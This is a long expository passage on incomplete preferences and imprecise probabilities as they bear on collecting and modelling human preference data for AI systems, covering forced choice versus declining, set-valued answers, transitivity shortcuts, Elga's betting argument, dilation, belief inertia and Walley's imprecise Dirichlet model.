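Benavoli and colleagues distinguish limited discernment from what they regard as proper incomparability, in which a person has several utilities at once. In their worked example, a person has two utilities. One option scores 9.47 and 3.05, a second scores 9.10 and 8.88, and a third scores 7.25 and 1.79. The person prefers the first option to the third because it is better on both utilities. Asked to choose between the first and second, they name both, because each is better on one utility. They can easily see the difference between these two options, which is nearly 6 points on the second utility, so limited discernment does not explain their answer.

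Philosophers often test for incomparability by improving one option slightly. Someone who finds two replies exactly equally good should then prefer the improved one. Someone with competing aims will usually still be unable to choose, and so may someone with limited discernment, if the improvement is too small to notice. Larger improvements distinguish these last two cases. Under the set-valued rule, raising one option's utility by more than $2\sigma$ always produces a preference for it. In the two-utility example, no improvement to the option's first score will produce a preference, because the option would still lose on the second. An analyst could therefore make A much warmer without changing its exactness, then ask again. If people still can't choose, limited discernment is an unlikely explanation.

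Modern utility theory began by assuming that preferences have no gaps. This assumption, called completeness, requires that, for any two options, a person prefers one or finds them equally good. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who used the assumption in the 1940s, doubted that it was realistic. In 1962 Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it. His utility function gives a higher number to whatever the person prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference, because the function also ranks options that the person has not ranked. The scores in a reward model have the same defect, because they put every pair of replies in order, including pairs on which the people who supplied the data had no view.

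Later theorists replaced the single function with a set. The economist Truman Bewley kept a single utility function but allowed many probability distributions, so that a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under all of them. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a person can also be in unresolved conflict about values, and may then choose any option that is best by at least one of the standards they haven't ruled out. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) removes completeness from a standard list of axioms and shows that a convex set of expected utilities represents preferences that satisfy the rest. The members of this set can differ in their probabilities, their utilities or both.

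The difference matters for preference data because the gaps need different remedies. Suppose the two replies concern a medicine. A rater may be unable to choose because she doesn't know whether B gives the right dose. A fact-check would fill that gap in her beliefs, but it wouldn't help if she knows the dose is right and can't say how to weigh exactness against kindness to a frightened patient.

Some analysts reply that people have complete preferences and merely report them with errors. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) counters that people's choices also shift in predictable ways when only the form of the question changes. It describes an experiment about a polluted beach, which one programme would clean completely for $750,000 a year and another would clean partially for $250,000. When asked to choose, 48% of 104 people took the full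 clean-up. The researchers asked another 170 people to fill in a missing value that would make the two programmes equally good, and inferred their choices from the answers. Only 12% of these inferred choices favoured the full clean-up. Random error would not push the answers so far in one direction.

Cailloux and Destercke define a preference as an attraction that stays the same over a reasonable time and when the presentation changes in irrelevant ways. By that definition, the beach experiment shows that some people had no preference. A researcher can keep completeness by limiting the claim to one type of question, as some experimental psychologists do, and Cailloux and Destercke accept that this can be justified. But the resulting model describes only answers to that type of question, and developers of AI systems usually want it to describe more.

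### How a forced choice makes a rational person look careless

What does a person do when she has competing aims and the questionnaire demands a choice? Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she combines her two utilities into one, giving weight $w$ to the first and $1-w$ to the second. Because she has no settled exchange rate between them, the weight varies from one question to the next around some average $t$. They prove that, if the variation is small, a learner watching her choices sees approximately

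$$P(A \succ B) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are A's leads on the two utilities and $\tau$ measures how much the weight varies. This is the forced-choice formula for limited discernment again, with one change. The amount of noise now depends on the pair, and it is large when the two utilities pull strongly in opposite directions.

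Suppose A scores 2 higher than B on warmth and 2 lower on exactness, and a person's weight on warmth varies with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.095. She picks A whenever the weight is above 0.5, which happens about 70% of the time. Her answers to this question look the same as those of someone in population (a), who wavers over a single scale. Her switching between A and B violates the usual axioms of rational preference, although both of her utilities are stable. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a fully rational person will appear to have limited rationality, and argue that this affects when an AI system should hand decisions back to that person.

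The learner can detect the mistake because the noise varies between pairs. In the example, A is ahead by 0.2 on average. If another reply led by 0.2 on both warmth and exactness, she would choose it every time, because no weighting could reverse the result. A model with one noise level for all pairs predicts the same choice rate for both questions, so it will be wrong about at least one. If people are erratic on some pairs and steady on others with a similar average gap, an analyst therefore has reason to suspect competing aims. But some pairs may simply be harder to judge, and forced answers alone don't rule that out.

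The result also depends on how people resolve the conflict. Someone who always lets warmth decide when the two aims clash would answer consistently and look like a person who simply prefers warmth. Benavoli and colleagues mention other mechanisms that produce the same apparent irrationality, but their theorem covers only varying weights. They call the current way of collecting preference data for AI systems "flawed from the start", but they prove only that forced choice can mislead a learner. How often it does so depends on how common competing aims are among real raters, which they don't measure. Their remedy is to let people report that they can't compare two options, and then to learn several utilities at once.

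Some aims can't be expressed in any of the four formats. Flanigan and Si show that forced comparisons of single cases reveal nothing about an aim that concerns how the cases balance out. Suppose someone must say who should get each of two benefits, her brother or a stranger. She cares mostly that each of them gets one, and a little about her family. When she is asked about one benefit alone, her concern for balance favours her brother if the stranger is getting the other benefit, and the stranger if her brother is. These cancel out, so only her small preference for family decides the answer. A learner with unlimited answers of this kind will infer that her brother should get both benefits, which is close to the worst outcome by her own standards. Letting her answer "I cannot compare these" would at least alert the learner to a problem, but she could say what she wants only if she were asked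 about the two benefits together.

### Experiments in which people could decline

Some researchers have compared people who must choose with people who may decline to. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked 122 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in 15 comparisons each. Sixty of them had to choose a patient. The other 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

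A common assumption is that people who decline to choose see the options as equal. The researchers tested two versions of it. If indecisive people would split like everyone else, an analyst can drop their votes, and if they are balanced between the two patients, the analyst can give each patient half a vote. Neither method matched the results from people who had to choose, who gave 83% of their votes to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that could flip a coin, dropping the coin votes gave 89%, and splitting them gave 77%. Both differences from 83% were too large to put down to chance.

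These figures imply that the people who asked for a coin leaned towards the more popular patient. Assuming the two groups would have voted alike under the same rules, about 71% of the coin votes would have had to go to that patient for the second group to match the first group's 83%. The forced-choice results don't show that almost a third of the answers were reluctant, and the coin results don't show which way the reluctant people leaned. A questionnaire can collect both facts by letting people decline and then asking what they would pick if they had to.

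One example from these studies fits none of the theories above. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the patient who drank less, but when they could flip a coin, most did. Competing aims can't explain this, because no feature favours the heavier drinker. Limited discernment can't either, because it would predict nearly even votes under forced choice. Most likely, people saw the difference but thought one drink a week was a poor reason to deny someone a kidney. If so, forcing them to choose produced a nearly unanimous preference based on a difference that most of them wanted to ignore.

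McElfresh and colleagues ran a larger study of why people decline. They gave 132 people 40 comparisons each, with the coin available, and fitted several models separately to each of the 106 who used it at least once. The model in which people decline when the patients are close in value ranked first for 29 of them, and the model in which they decline when both patients seem deserving ranked first for 22. The conflict model, in which people decline unless one patient is better on every feature, ranked first for nobody. A small neural network not based on any theory ranked first for 30, but it had the worst median fit to answers held back for testing.

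This seems to be evidence against the theory of competing aims, but the test was narrow. Each model learned from only 20 answers per person, and the researchers tried only one, strict version of conflict, which they describe as one example among other possible ones. Their conclusion that no single explanation fits everyone is easier to accept. The wording of the options also matters. "Flip a coin" is a decision about how to allocate a kidney, and someone who can compare the patients might still choose it out of fairness or to avoid responsibility.

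More recently, Flanigan and Si reread interviews from an earlier kidney study in which 20 people had each talked through three comparisons. They looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or saying that the choice was hard. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one sign, and eight did so on at least two of the three comparisons. This supports the claim that indecision is common, although people also hedge and correct themselves while thinking aloud on the way to a firm view.

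They then simulated people with known aims to see what a learner gains from reports of indecision. These reports considerably reduced the number of questions the learner needed, even when the simulated people didn't say whether they were conflicted or indifferent. The reports helped because they place the person near the point where their preference switches from one option to the other, and a learner gains most from questions near that point. When the simulated people instead had to choose, and resolved their indecision by a rule that the learner's model didn't account for, accuracy fell a lot on some measures and modestly on others. Real people may also decline to choose for other reasons, such as tiredness, in which case a simulation where every report is sincere will overstate the benefit.

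Charging people for refusing to choose can discourage casual refusals. Cailloux and Destercke cite a 2006 proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to count two options as incomparable when a person will pay a small price to postpone the decision. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, but someone who expects to see the difference more clearly tomorrow does. Willingness to pay therefore rules out indifference, but it doesn't show which of the other states the person is in.

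### What a set-valued answer means

When a person names several options, the set can mean two things. Couso and Dubois set out the distinction in 2014, in terms that many statisticians have since adopted. Under the ontic reading, the set itself is the fact the analyst wants to know. For example, "French and Dutch" is a complete answer to the question of which languages a person speaks. Under the epistemic reading, only one member of the set is true, and the others are included because the speaker doesn't know which, as in "She was born in France or Belgium."

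Pollsters usually ask voters to name one party, so undecided voters guess, decline to answer or are left out of the figures. Kreiss, Augustin and colleagues have proposed letting them name every party they are still considering. *Consideration Set Sampling to Analyze Undecided Respondents* (2023) describes a survey of 5,076 voters that the German polling institute Civey ran eight weeks before the 2021 federal election, in which 22.8% named more than one party. The method needed only one extra question.

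*Towards a Paradigmatic Shift in Pre-election Polling Adequately Including Still Undecided Voters* (2021) describes the ontic reading as treating indecision as a position with characteristics of its own. Under this reading, the answers are complete, and the 22.8% is a finding about the electorate. Analysts can ask who hesitates between the Greens and the Social Democrats, and how these people differ from the committed supporters of either party.

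A forecast needs the epistemic reading, because each voter will cast only one main party vote. Among 1,000 voters with the same share of undecided people, 772 name one party and 228 name several. Suppose that 150 name only the Greens and another 90 name the Greens along with other parties (these two figures are invented). The Greens get 15% if all 90 vote for other parties and 24% if all 90 vote Green. These are the lower and upper probabilities of a Green vote, and the credal set contains the probability distributions that result from every way of dividing the undecided voters among the parties they named.

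Leaving out the undecided, as is usual, gives 150 out of 772, or 19.4%. That figure is inside the interval, but it depends on undecided voters dividing as decided ones do. *Consideration Set Sampling to Analyze Undecided Respondents* cites evidence that the two groups differ. The interval also depends on an assumption, that people will vote for one of the parties they named. In eight weeks some will switch to a party they didn't name and some will stay at home.

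The same choice arises with preference data. Suppose ten people compare the two replies, and five name only A, two name only B and three name both. Under the epistemic reading, each of the three has a preference that the answers don't show, so the share who prefer A is somewhere between 50% and 80%. Under the ontic reading, if "both" means that either reply would do, exactly 80% would accept A and exactly 50% would accept B.

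The models of Benavoli and colleagues suggest that the right reading depends on why the person is undecided. When discernment is limited, one option has the higher utility but the person can't see which, so the epistemic reading fits and better questions could shrink the set. When aims compete, there is no hidden answer, and the set describes the person's actual state. An analyst who takes the epistemic reading in that case will keep collecting answers to narrow an interval that contains no true value. People with competing aims may also be unhappy with both options, in which case it would be wrong to count them as accepting both.

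### Skipping questions that earlier answers settle

Richer answer formats take more effort, so researchers look for ways to ask fewer questions. One way is to assume transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Information Efficient Learning of Complexly Structured Preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2022) uses transitivity to skip any pair that earlier answers have settled. For example, ten options make 45 pairs, but they can be ranked with at most 25 questions by adding one option at a time. Each new option is compared with the middle option in the range where it could still belong, until its place is found.

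That count assumes the person can rank every pair. If she prefers A to B and can't compare B with C, she might prefer A to C or be unable to compare them, so the analyst has to ask about A and C. The more pairs she can't compare, the fewer questions transitivity lets the analyst skip.

Strictly, the method imposes consistency on people's answers and can't correct them, because it never obtains the answer that might have conflicted with the others. If an analyst asks about all three pairs and the answers form a circle, the analyst knows that something is wrong and can ask again or look for the ranking that disagrees with the fewest answers. An analyst who skips the third pair records a consistent ranking whatever the person would have said about it.

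If a person has one utility and makes random errors, inferring the answer for a third pair from the answers for the other two loses little accuracy. Suppose that A's utility exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 1, with $\sigma = 1$ in the forced-choice model. When the answers for A versus B and B versus C imply an order for A and C, that order is correct 91% of the time. Asking about A and C directly would give the right answer 92% of the time.

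Inferring a preference by transitivity can give the wrong answer if the person's way of judging isn't transitive. Cailloux and Destercke give an example that can be adapted to replies. Score three replies from 0 to 2 on warmth, exactness and brevity, so that A gets (2, 0, 1), B gets (1, 2, 0) and C gets (0, 1, 2). A person who favours whichever reply is better on more counts will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The method would ask about the first two pairs and record that she prefers A to C, the opposite of what she would have said.

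One argument for imposing transitivity anyway is that people often want to be consistent and fail. Rodemann and colleagues would prefer to align AI systems with the principles people state, because they argue that people are reasonably good at stating rational principles and rather bad at following them. If the person in the example looked at her circle of answers and said she had made a mistake, the inferred answer would be closer to what she wants than her own choice. She might equally say that she means to choose whichever option wins on two counts out of three, and that she doesn't mind the circle. Cailloux and Destercke similarly distinguish describing how people choose from modelling how they would choose by rules they accept after careful thought. Transitivity is safe to assume for the second purpose only if the people concerned accept it.

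An analyst can check this by asking about a random sample of the skipped pairs. In the ten-option example, asking about five of the 20 skipped pairs would bring the total to 30 questions, compared with 45 for every pair. If the direct answers contradict the inferred ones much more often than people contradict themselves when they see the same pair twice, the assumption is changing their answers. The analyst can then show them the contradictions and ask which answer they stand by.

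## Deciding between one probability and a set of probabilities

After collecting preference data, an analyst has to decide how to express the remaining uncertainty. She can give a single probability, such as a 70% chance that the next person picks A, or a set of probabilities (a credal set), such as every value from 35% to 93%. Statisticians and philosophers have argued about this choice for about a century, mostly using examples about coins, urns and the weather, but their arguments also apply to preference data.

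### What a single number leaves out

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a reader will prefer reply A to reply B. She may have watched a thousand readers split evenly, or she may know nothing about the replies. The probability is the same in both cases, but in the first it rests on more evidence. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes described this as a difference in the weight of evidence. He wrote that new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight because it gives the conclusion a firmer basis. Keynes also denied that every probability has a numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

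A credal set can distinguish a known probability from an unknown one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with coins. A coin known to be fair gets a set with one member, 0.5, while a coin of unknown bias gets a set containing every value from 0 to 1.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem suggests that people act on the difference between one probability and a set of probabilities. The urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between betting on red and betting on blue, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "blue or yellow". Every bet pays the same prize.

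| Bet | Winning marbles | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer to bet on red rather than blue, but on "blue or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". In both cases they take the bet with the known chance. No single probability distribution can justify both choices for someone who maximises expected winnings. The first requires red to be more probable than blue, while the second requires blue to be more probable than red, because yellow wins in both bets and cancels out. A credal set that fixes red at 1/3 and lets blue range from 0 to 2/3 can accommodate both choices if the decision rule penalises unknown odds.

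The philosopher Katie Steele points out that this works only if the person has no precise probability for blue. If she had one but couldn't state it, some distribution would fit her choices, and none does. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest instead that people are applying a habit from everyday life, where someone who offers a bet may have rigged it. Precise probabilities can model that suspicion, they say. Some experiments have also found that the pattern is rarer than most people assume. Even if everyone chose this way, that wouldn't show they were right to.

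### Describing the same ignorance in different ways

Bayesians express beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. A Bayesian with no evidence often spreads probability evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how she describes them. Suppose she knows only that between 50% and 90% of people prefer A. She could spread her probability evenly over that percentage, over the odds (from 1 to 9), or over A's lead in the Bradley–Terry model (from 0 to about 2.2), which all describe the same quantity. The chance that more than 70% of people prefer A is 50% if she uses the percentage, 83% if she uses the odds and 61% if she uses the lead.

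The philosopher Jake Chandler used this to argue for sets. He says that someone who suspends judgement about a quantity should treat ranges of equal size alike, and should also suspend judgement about the same quantity described another way. No single distribution meets both requirements, but the set of all distributions over the range does. Jon Williamson, who defends single probabilities, replies that the choice of description is itself some evidence. That is plausible when the analyst has a reason to think in terms of leads, but much less so when she uses them because her software does.

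### Buying and selling prices

Peter Walley's 1991 book interprets the two ends of the interval as a buying price and a selling price. In the older theory of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a single fair price. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if the next person picks A. Someone who puts the chance at 70% will buy the ticket for anything below 70 cents and sell it for anything above. For Walley, the lower probability is the highest price at which she is sure she would buy, and the upper probability is the lowest at which she is sure she would sell. After the ten answers, she would buy at up to 35 cents, sell at 93 cents or more, and decline to trade in between.

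De Finetti's bettor must be willing to take at least one side of every trade, however little she knows, whereas Walley's can refuse both. The gap between her buying and selling prices doesn't expose Walley's bettor to a sure loss. She would pay 35 cents for the ticket on A and 7 cents for a matching ticket on B, a total of 42 cents for two tickets, one of which is certain to pay $1.

Williamson objects that someone who can't compare her options can't decide between them. Defenders of sets of probabilities answer that sets are meant to represent this inability. That is a fair answer if the goal is to describe belief, but a developer who must release one of two replies also needs a decision rule.

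### Groups that disagree

Averaging a group's opinions can produce one that nobody in the group holds. Suppose two analysts predict whether Ana and Ben will prefer A. One gives each of them a chance of 1/3, the other gives each 2/3, and both analysts treat Ana's and Ben's preferences as independent. The average gives each person a chance of 1/2, but the chance that both prefer A is 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires. Someone who held the average opinion and learned that Ana prefers A would raise Ben's chance from 50% to about 56%, which neither analyst would do.

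The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this calculation, in abstract form, as a reason to keep both opinions. The set must then exclude their averages, so it can't be convex. This is awkward for Isaac Levi, who argued for representing conflict with sets and for making those sets convex.

A Bayesian can reply that raising Ben's chance is sensible, because Ana's answer is evidence for the more optimistic analyst. This reply works if one analyst is right and nobody knows which, but not when people disagree about what they want, as in population (b), because neither side is mistaken.

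Averaging has a further problem, which Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish identified in 1989. When the members of a group differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, a compromise between them can violate a preference they all share. The only way to avoid this with a single probability and a single utility function is to adopt one member's views outright.

### The Bayesian reply: a distribution over probabilities

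Bayesians can address the complaint about weight of evidence by using a second-order distribution over the unknown rate $p$, whose spread reflects how much evidence there is. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and mean $a/(a+b)$. Here $a$ and $b$ behave like counts of answers for A and for B, so each new answer adds 1 to one of them. Beta(7,3) and Beta(700,300) both have a mean of 0.7, but the second corresponds to a hundred times as many answers.

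| | Beta(7,3) | Beta(700,300) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next person picks A | 70% | 70% |
| Standard deviation of the rate | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Mean after one more answer, for B | 0.636 | 0.699 |
| Mean after ten more answers, all for B | 0.350 | 0.693 |
| Chance that most people prefer B | 9% | practically 0% |
| Fair price of $1 if the next ten people all pick A | 8.7 cents | 2.9 cents |

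Both beliefs lead to the same bet on the next answer, but ten answers for B would reverse the first belief and barely change the second. This is a difference in what the philosopher Brian Skyrms calls resiliency. A developer with the first belief also has a reason to pay for more answers, because there is a 9% chance that the reply she would favour is the less popular one. So Bayesians can represent the amount of evidence.

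Resiliency still gives no reason to prefer a single bet on the well-tested rate to a single bet on the poorly tested one. Defenders of sets of probabilities count this against the Bayesian, because people have that preference. A Bayesian can reply that there is nothing to explain, since she estimates a 70% chance of winning either bet.

A more serious difficulty is choosing the prior, the second-order distribution that the analyst holds before any answers arrive. To end at exactly Beta(7,3) after ten answers, she would have to start from Beta(0,0), which isn't a proper probability distribution because its total is infinite. If she starts from the uniform Beta(1,1), the estimate is 67%. If she expects most pairs of replies to be close and starts from Beta(10,10), it is 57%. After 1,000 answers, 700 of them for A, all three priors give about 70%. With ten answers the choice of prior matters,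 and the answers can't have informed it because it came before them. If she used a distribution over the possible priors, she would have to choose that distribution too. An analyst who uses a set can keep all three priors and report 57% to 70% after ten answers.

But she also has to choose the set, and the ten answers don't show that these three priors are the right ones. Even the interval from 35% to 93% depends on the convention of using 95% confidence, and at 99% it would run from 26% to 96%. Sometimes there is evidence for a prior, as when a developer has already collected answers on thousands of similar pairs and knows roughly how large the gaps between replies tend to be. The objection that she chose her prior without evidence is then much weaker.

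Carr (2019) defends precise probabilities by arguing that someone who doubts which probability the evidence supports should represent that doubt with precise probabilities too. Carr argues that any reason for using a set of probabilities supports this approach equally well. This may describe an ideal reasoner, but it gives an analyst with ten answers little help in choosing her probabilities.

### Elga's bets

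The best-known argument against sets of probabilities concerns how to act on them. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) starts with a case that favours sets, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No particular number seems right for the chance that toothpaste comes next, and an interval such as 10% to 80% looks reasonable. Elga then asks how a person with such an interval should bet.

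Suppose a person's probability interval for rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%. Someone offers her two bets, one right after the other, and tells her about both in advance.

- **The dry bet** wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains.
- **The rain bet** wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Someone with a precise probability will always take at least one, because the dry bet is worth taking when the chance of rain is below 60% and the rain bet when it is above 40%. For the person with the interval, the dry bet's expected value ranges from a $12.50 gain to a $5 loss, and the rain bet's from a $7.50 loss to a $10 gain. It seems she may refuse either one. But if she refuses both, she gets nothing instead of a certain $5.

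Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. Levi, Walley and others have proposed rules that allow her to refuse both bets. Elga finds that absurd, though he admits he has no further argument against someone who accepts it. She could instead bet as if the chance of rain were 45%, the midpoint of her interval. She would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and Elga asks why anyone who accepts a precise price would object to a precise probability.

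Another proposal is that refusing the dry bet narrows her interval to 60–80%, so she then accepts the rain bet. Elga replies that, by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would make her confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Two other proposals are that she plans to accept the rain bet once she has refused the dry one, and that refusing both bets is irrational although each refusal is permissible alone. Elga answers both with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. The rain bet has the same payoffs for Sally whether or not she was offered the dry bet earlier, so he thinks rationality can't require her to choose differently in the two cases.

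Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that one rule escapes the argument, a point he credits to Teddy Seidenfeld and, separately, to Sahlin and Weirich. Under this rule, a person judges each option by its worst expected value across the set. If she takes the dry bet, she can see that she will then take the rain bet too, because both together guarantee $5. If she refuses the dry bet, she will also refuse the rain bet, because its worst expected value is a loss of $7.50, and end with nothing. So she takes both. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule on these grounds in *Unsharp sharpness*. Elga notes a drawback, which is that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

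In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reject some of Elga's assumptions as too strong. They defend rules that merely permit a person to refuse both bets. They also say that a similar argument would show that any two goods can be compared, so Elga's argument seems to prove too much.

Elga's argument about bets has a parallel in preference data. Suppose a person has two competing aims for a reply, warmth and exactness. One edit adds 3 points of warmth and removes 2 of exactness, and another adds 3 points of exactness and removes 2 of warmth. She can't compare either edit with leaving the reply alone, so she may turn down both, although together they would have added a point of each. Anyone who thinks Elga has refuted imprecise probabilities should probably say that her competing aims are irrational too. Those who find her reasonable can treat the lost points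 as a drawback of judging one edit at a time, which she could avoid by considering the two together.

### Learning that widens the interval

More evidence usually narrows the interval spanned by a set of probabilities but sometimes widens it, which statisticians call dilation. Roger White made dilation famous among philosophers in 2010 with a coin puzzle that has the same structure as a common gap in preference records.

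Suppose a computer tosses a fair coin to decide whether reply A appears on the left or the right of the screen. The analyst's record says only that the person picked the left-hand reply. It doesn't say which reply that was. Let $q$ be the chance that this person prefers A, and assume that the position on the screen doesn't affect her choice. Before reading the record, the analyst knows that A was on the left with probability 1/2. Afterwards,

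$$P(\text{A on left} \mid \text{picked left}) = \frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 (1-q)} = q.$$

Suppose the analyst's interval for $q$ is 35% to 93%. When she learns that the person picked the left-hand reply, her probability that A was on the left widens from exactly 50% to that same interval. If the person had picked the right-hand reply, it would have widened to 7–65%. She knows before she looks at the record that her probability will widen either way.

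Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, due to Ramsey and Good, that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose the analyst can pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A was on the left. Before reading the record, she expects to gain 5 cents. After reading it, if she judges the ticket by its worst expected value, she will refuse it whichever side the person picked. By that rule, she should pay up to 5 cents to avoid reading the record.

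White had two complaints. The information seems irrelevant to the coin, since the analyst doesn't know which reply the person prefers. It also seems wrong for someone to hold 50% today when she knows she will hold a wide interval tomorrow, after learning more. The second complaint rests on Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which people should match their present beliefs to what they expect to believe after learning more.

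James Joyce, a leading defender of sets, answers by treating the set as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. A member who thinks the person probably prefers A should take "picked left" as a sign that A was on the left, and a member who thinks the opposite should draw the opposite conclusion. The record is irrelevant only to a member who puts $q$ at exactly 50%. Each member also obeys the Reflection Principle. When $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the two records lead to the same interval but to different sets, because the members who raise their probability that A was on the left after "left" lower it after "right".

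In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey still finds Joyce's account untenable because combining it with the Reflection Principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs. He thinks defenders of the account must either find a compelling reason to drop the principle or accept a precise probability in White's case.

Joyce's committee seems to give the right answer about the screen. Once the analyst knows that the person picked left, the position of A depends entirely on what that person prefers, which the analyst doesn't know. But this defence weakens an earlier argument for sets. Reading the record gives her more evidence and also widens her interval, so the width of an interval can't be a measure of the weight of evidence. Conflicting evidence also causes this problem. If two reliable witnesses say opposite things about a coin's bias, the interval is wide even though there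 is more evidence than before they spoke.

### Sets that cannot learn

A set that starts with every probability from 0 to 1 never narrows. Suppose there are two hypotheses about readers in general. Under one, they pick A 70% of the time, and under the other 30%. Seven answers for A and three for B are $(7/3)^4$, or about 29.6, times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. If $r$ is the starting probability of the first hypothesis, the new one is

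$$\frac{29.6\,r}{29.6\,r + (1-r)}.$$

A starting value of 50% rises to 97%, and 1% rises to 23%. But 0 and 1 stay where they are, and the values in between still fill the whole range. Ten thousand more answers would not change that. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Levi discussed it in 1980.

Walley wasn't troubled by belief inertia. He regarded total ignorance as a trivial state that one can't expect to be useful in practice, and recommended starting with sets that represent near-total ignorance instead. If the range for $r$ starts at 1% to 99%, ten answers move it to between 23% and nearly 100%. Twenty answers that split fourteen to six raise the lower end to 90%. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and denies that total ignorance is ever a legitimate state of belief. Seamus Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) argues that belief inertia is not an issue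 for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

The repair brings back the problem that sets were meant to solve, because the analyst must choose the 1% with as little evidence as a Bayesian has for a prior. If the range starts at 0.1%, its lower end reaches only 3% after ten answers and 47% after twenty. As with a prior, the choice matters less as answers accumulate. The interval from 35% to 93% avoids this problem because it comes from a test applied to the answers and has no starting set. Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, recommends sets for representing complete ignorance and disagreement between equally competent people, but finds that they have shortcomings in inductive reasoning, which is where belief inertia causes problems.

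### Which arguments matter for which preference data

When there are many answers to one question, the choice between one probability and a set hardly matters, because the interval is narrow and Bayesians with quite different priors agree. A website that ranks AI models by thousands of votes can use single probabilities if its operators want to know the overall share of votes, not who voted each way.

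A second-order distribution is better than a credal set for deciding which question to ask next. The analyst needs to know how much an answer is likely to change her estimate, which requires weighting the candidate rates. A credal set has no weights, so it shows that an answer could matter but not how probable that is. A set that represents near-ignorance also narrows slowly at first, when the choice of questions matters most. Sets are harder to score as well, because no standard scoring rule rewards an honest report of a set, as *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) explains.

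When there are few answers and a mistake would be serious, the arguments about priors and redescription matter more. An analyst can check whether a decision changes across the set. The three priors above gave 57%, 67% and 70% after ten answers. If a developer only wants to know which of two new replies is more popular, all three estimates favour A, so the choice of prior doesn't affect her decision. If she has promised to replace an existing reply only when at least 60% of people prefer the new one, the first estimate falls below the threshold and the other two are above it. Her decision then depends on which prior she uses, and she should collect more answers if she can.

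The case for using a set of probabilities is strongest when collecting more answers won't provide the missing information. Suppose 70% of people prefer the warmer reply to a medical question and 70% prefer the shorter reply to a legal one, but different people answered the two questions. The share who would prefer both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. A developer who assumes the two preferences are independent will get 49%. A Bayesian can put a distribution over the possible overlaps, but more answers from separate groups won't correct it, so the result will always depend on her prior. The interval at least shows what can be concluded from the data, and it will shrink only if the developer asks the same people both questions.

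Dilation matters mainly when records leave out context, such as which side of the screen each reply appeared on. Recording that context is better than debating how to update without it.

A set also better describes a person with competing aims, or a group whose members want different things, because there is no true rate for a second-order distribution to estimate. But Elga's objection is strongest in these cases, because an AI system acting for such a person may make many small choices in a row. If the system treats an edit as optional whenever it can't rank making the edit against leaving things as they are, it can pass up a series of edits that together would have served all of the person's aims.

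## Computing the set from the answers and testing it

An analyst who represents her uncertainty with a credal set has to compute the set from the answers. Several methods do this, each with a different assumption about what the data leave undetermined. Seven choices of A out of ten can give quite different sets depending on the method.

### Counts of answers

Peter Walley published the best-known method in 1996, in a paper about guessing the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag. In his imprecise Dirichlet model, if $k$ of $n$ people chose A, the lower and upper probabilities that the next person chooses A are

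$$\underline{P}(A) = \frac{k}{n+s}, \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

The analyst picks $s$ in advance. It acts as a number of extra answers whose direction is unknown, which are all counted for B in the lower probability and for A in the upper probability. With $s = 2$, seven choices of A out of ten give an interval from 0.58 to 0.75, and seventy out of a hundred give 0.69 to 0.71.

The formula comes from a set of priors. For two options, each prior is a Beta distribution whose two counts add up to $s$, and the set contains every way of dividing $s$ between A and B. Each prior gives its own estimate after the answers arrive, and the interval runs from the smallest estimate to the largest. Before anyone has answered, the interval runs from 0 to 1, but the model still avoids belief inertia because each prior spreads its weight over all the rates between 0 and 1. With $s = 2$, a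 single answer for A narrows the interval to between 1/3 and 1.

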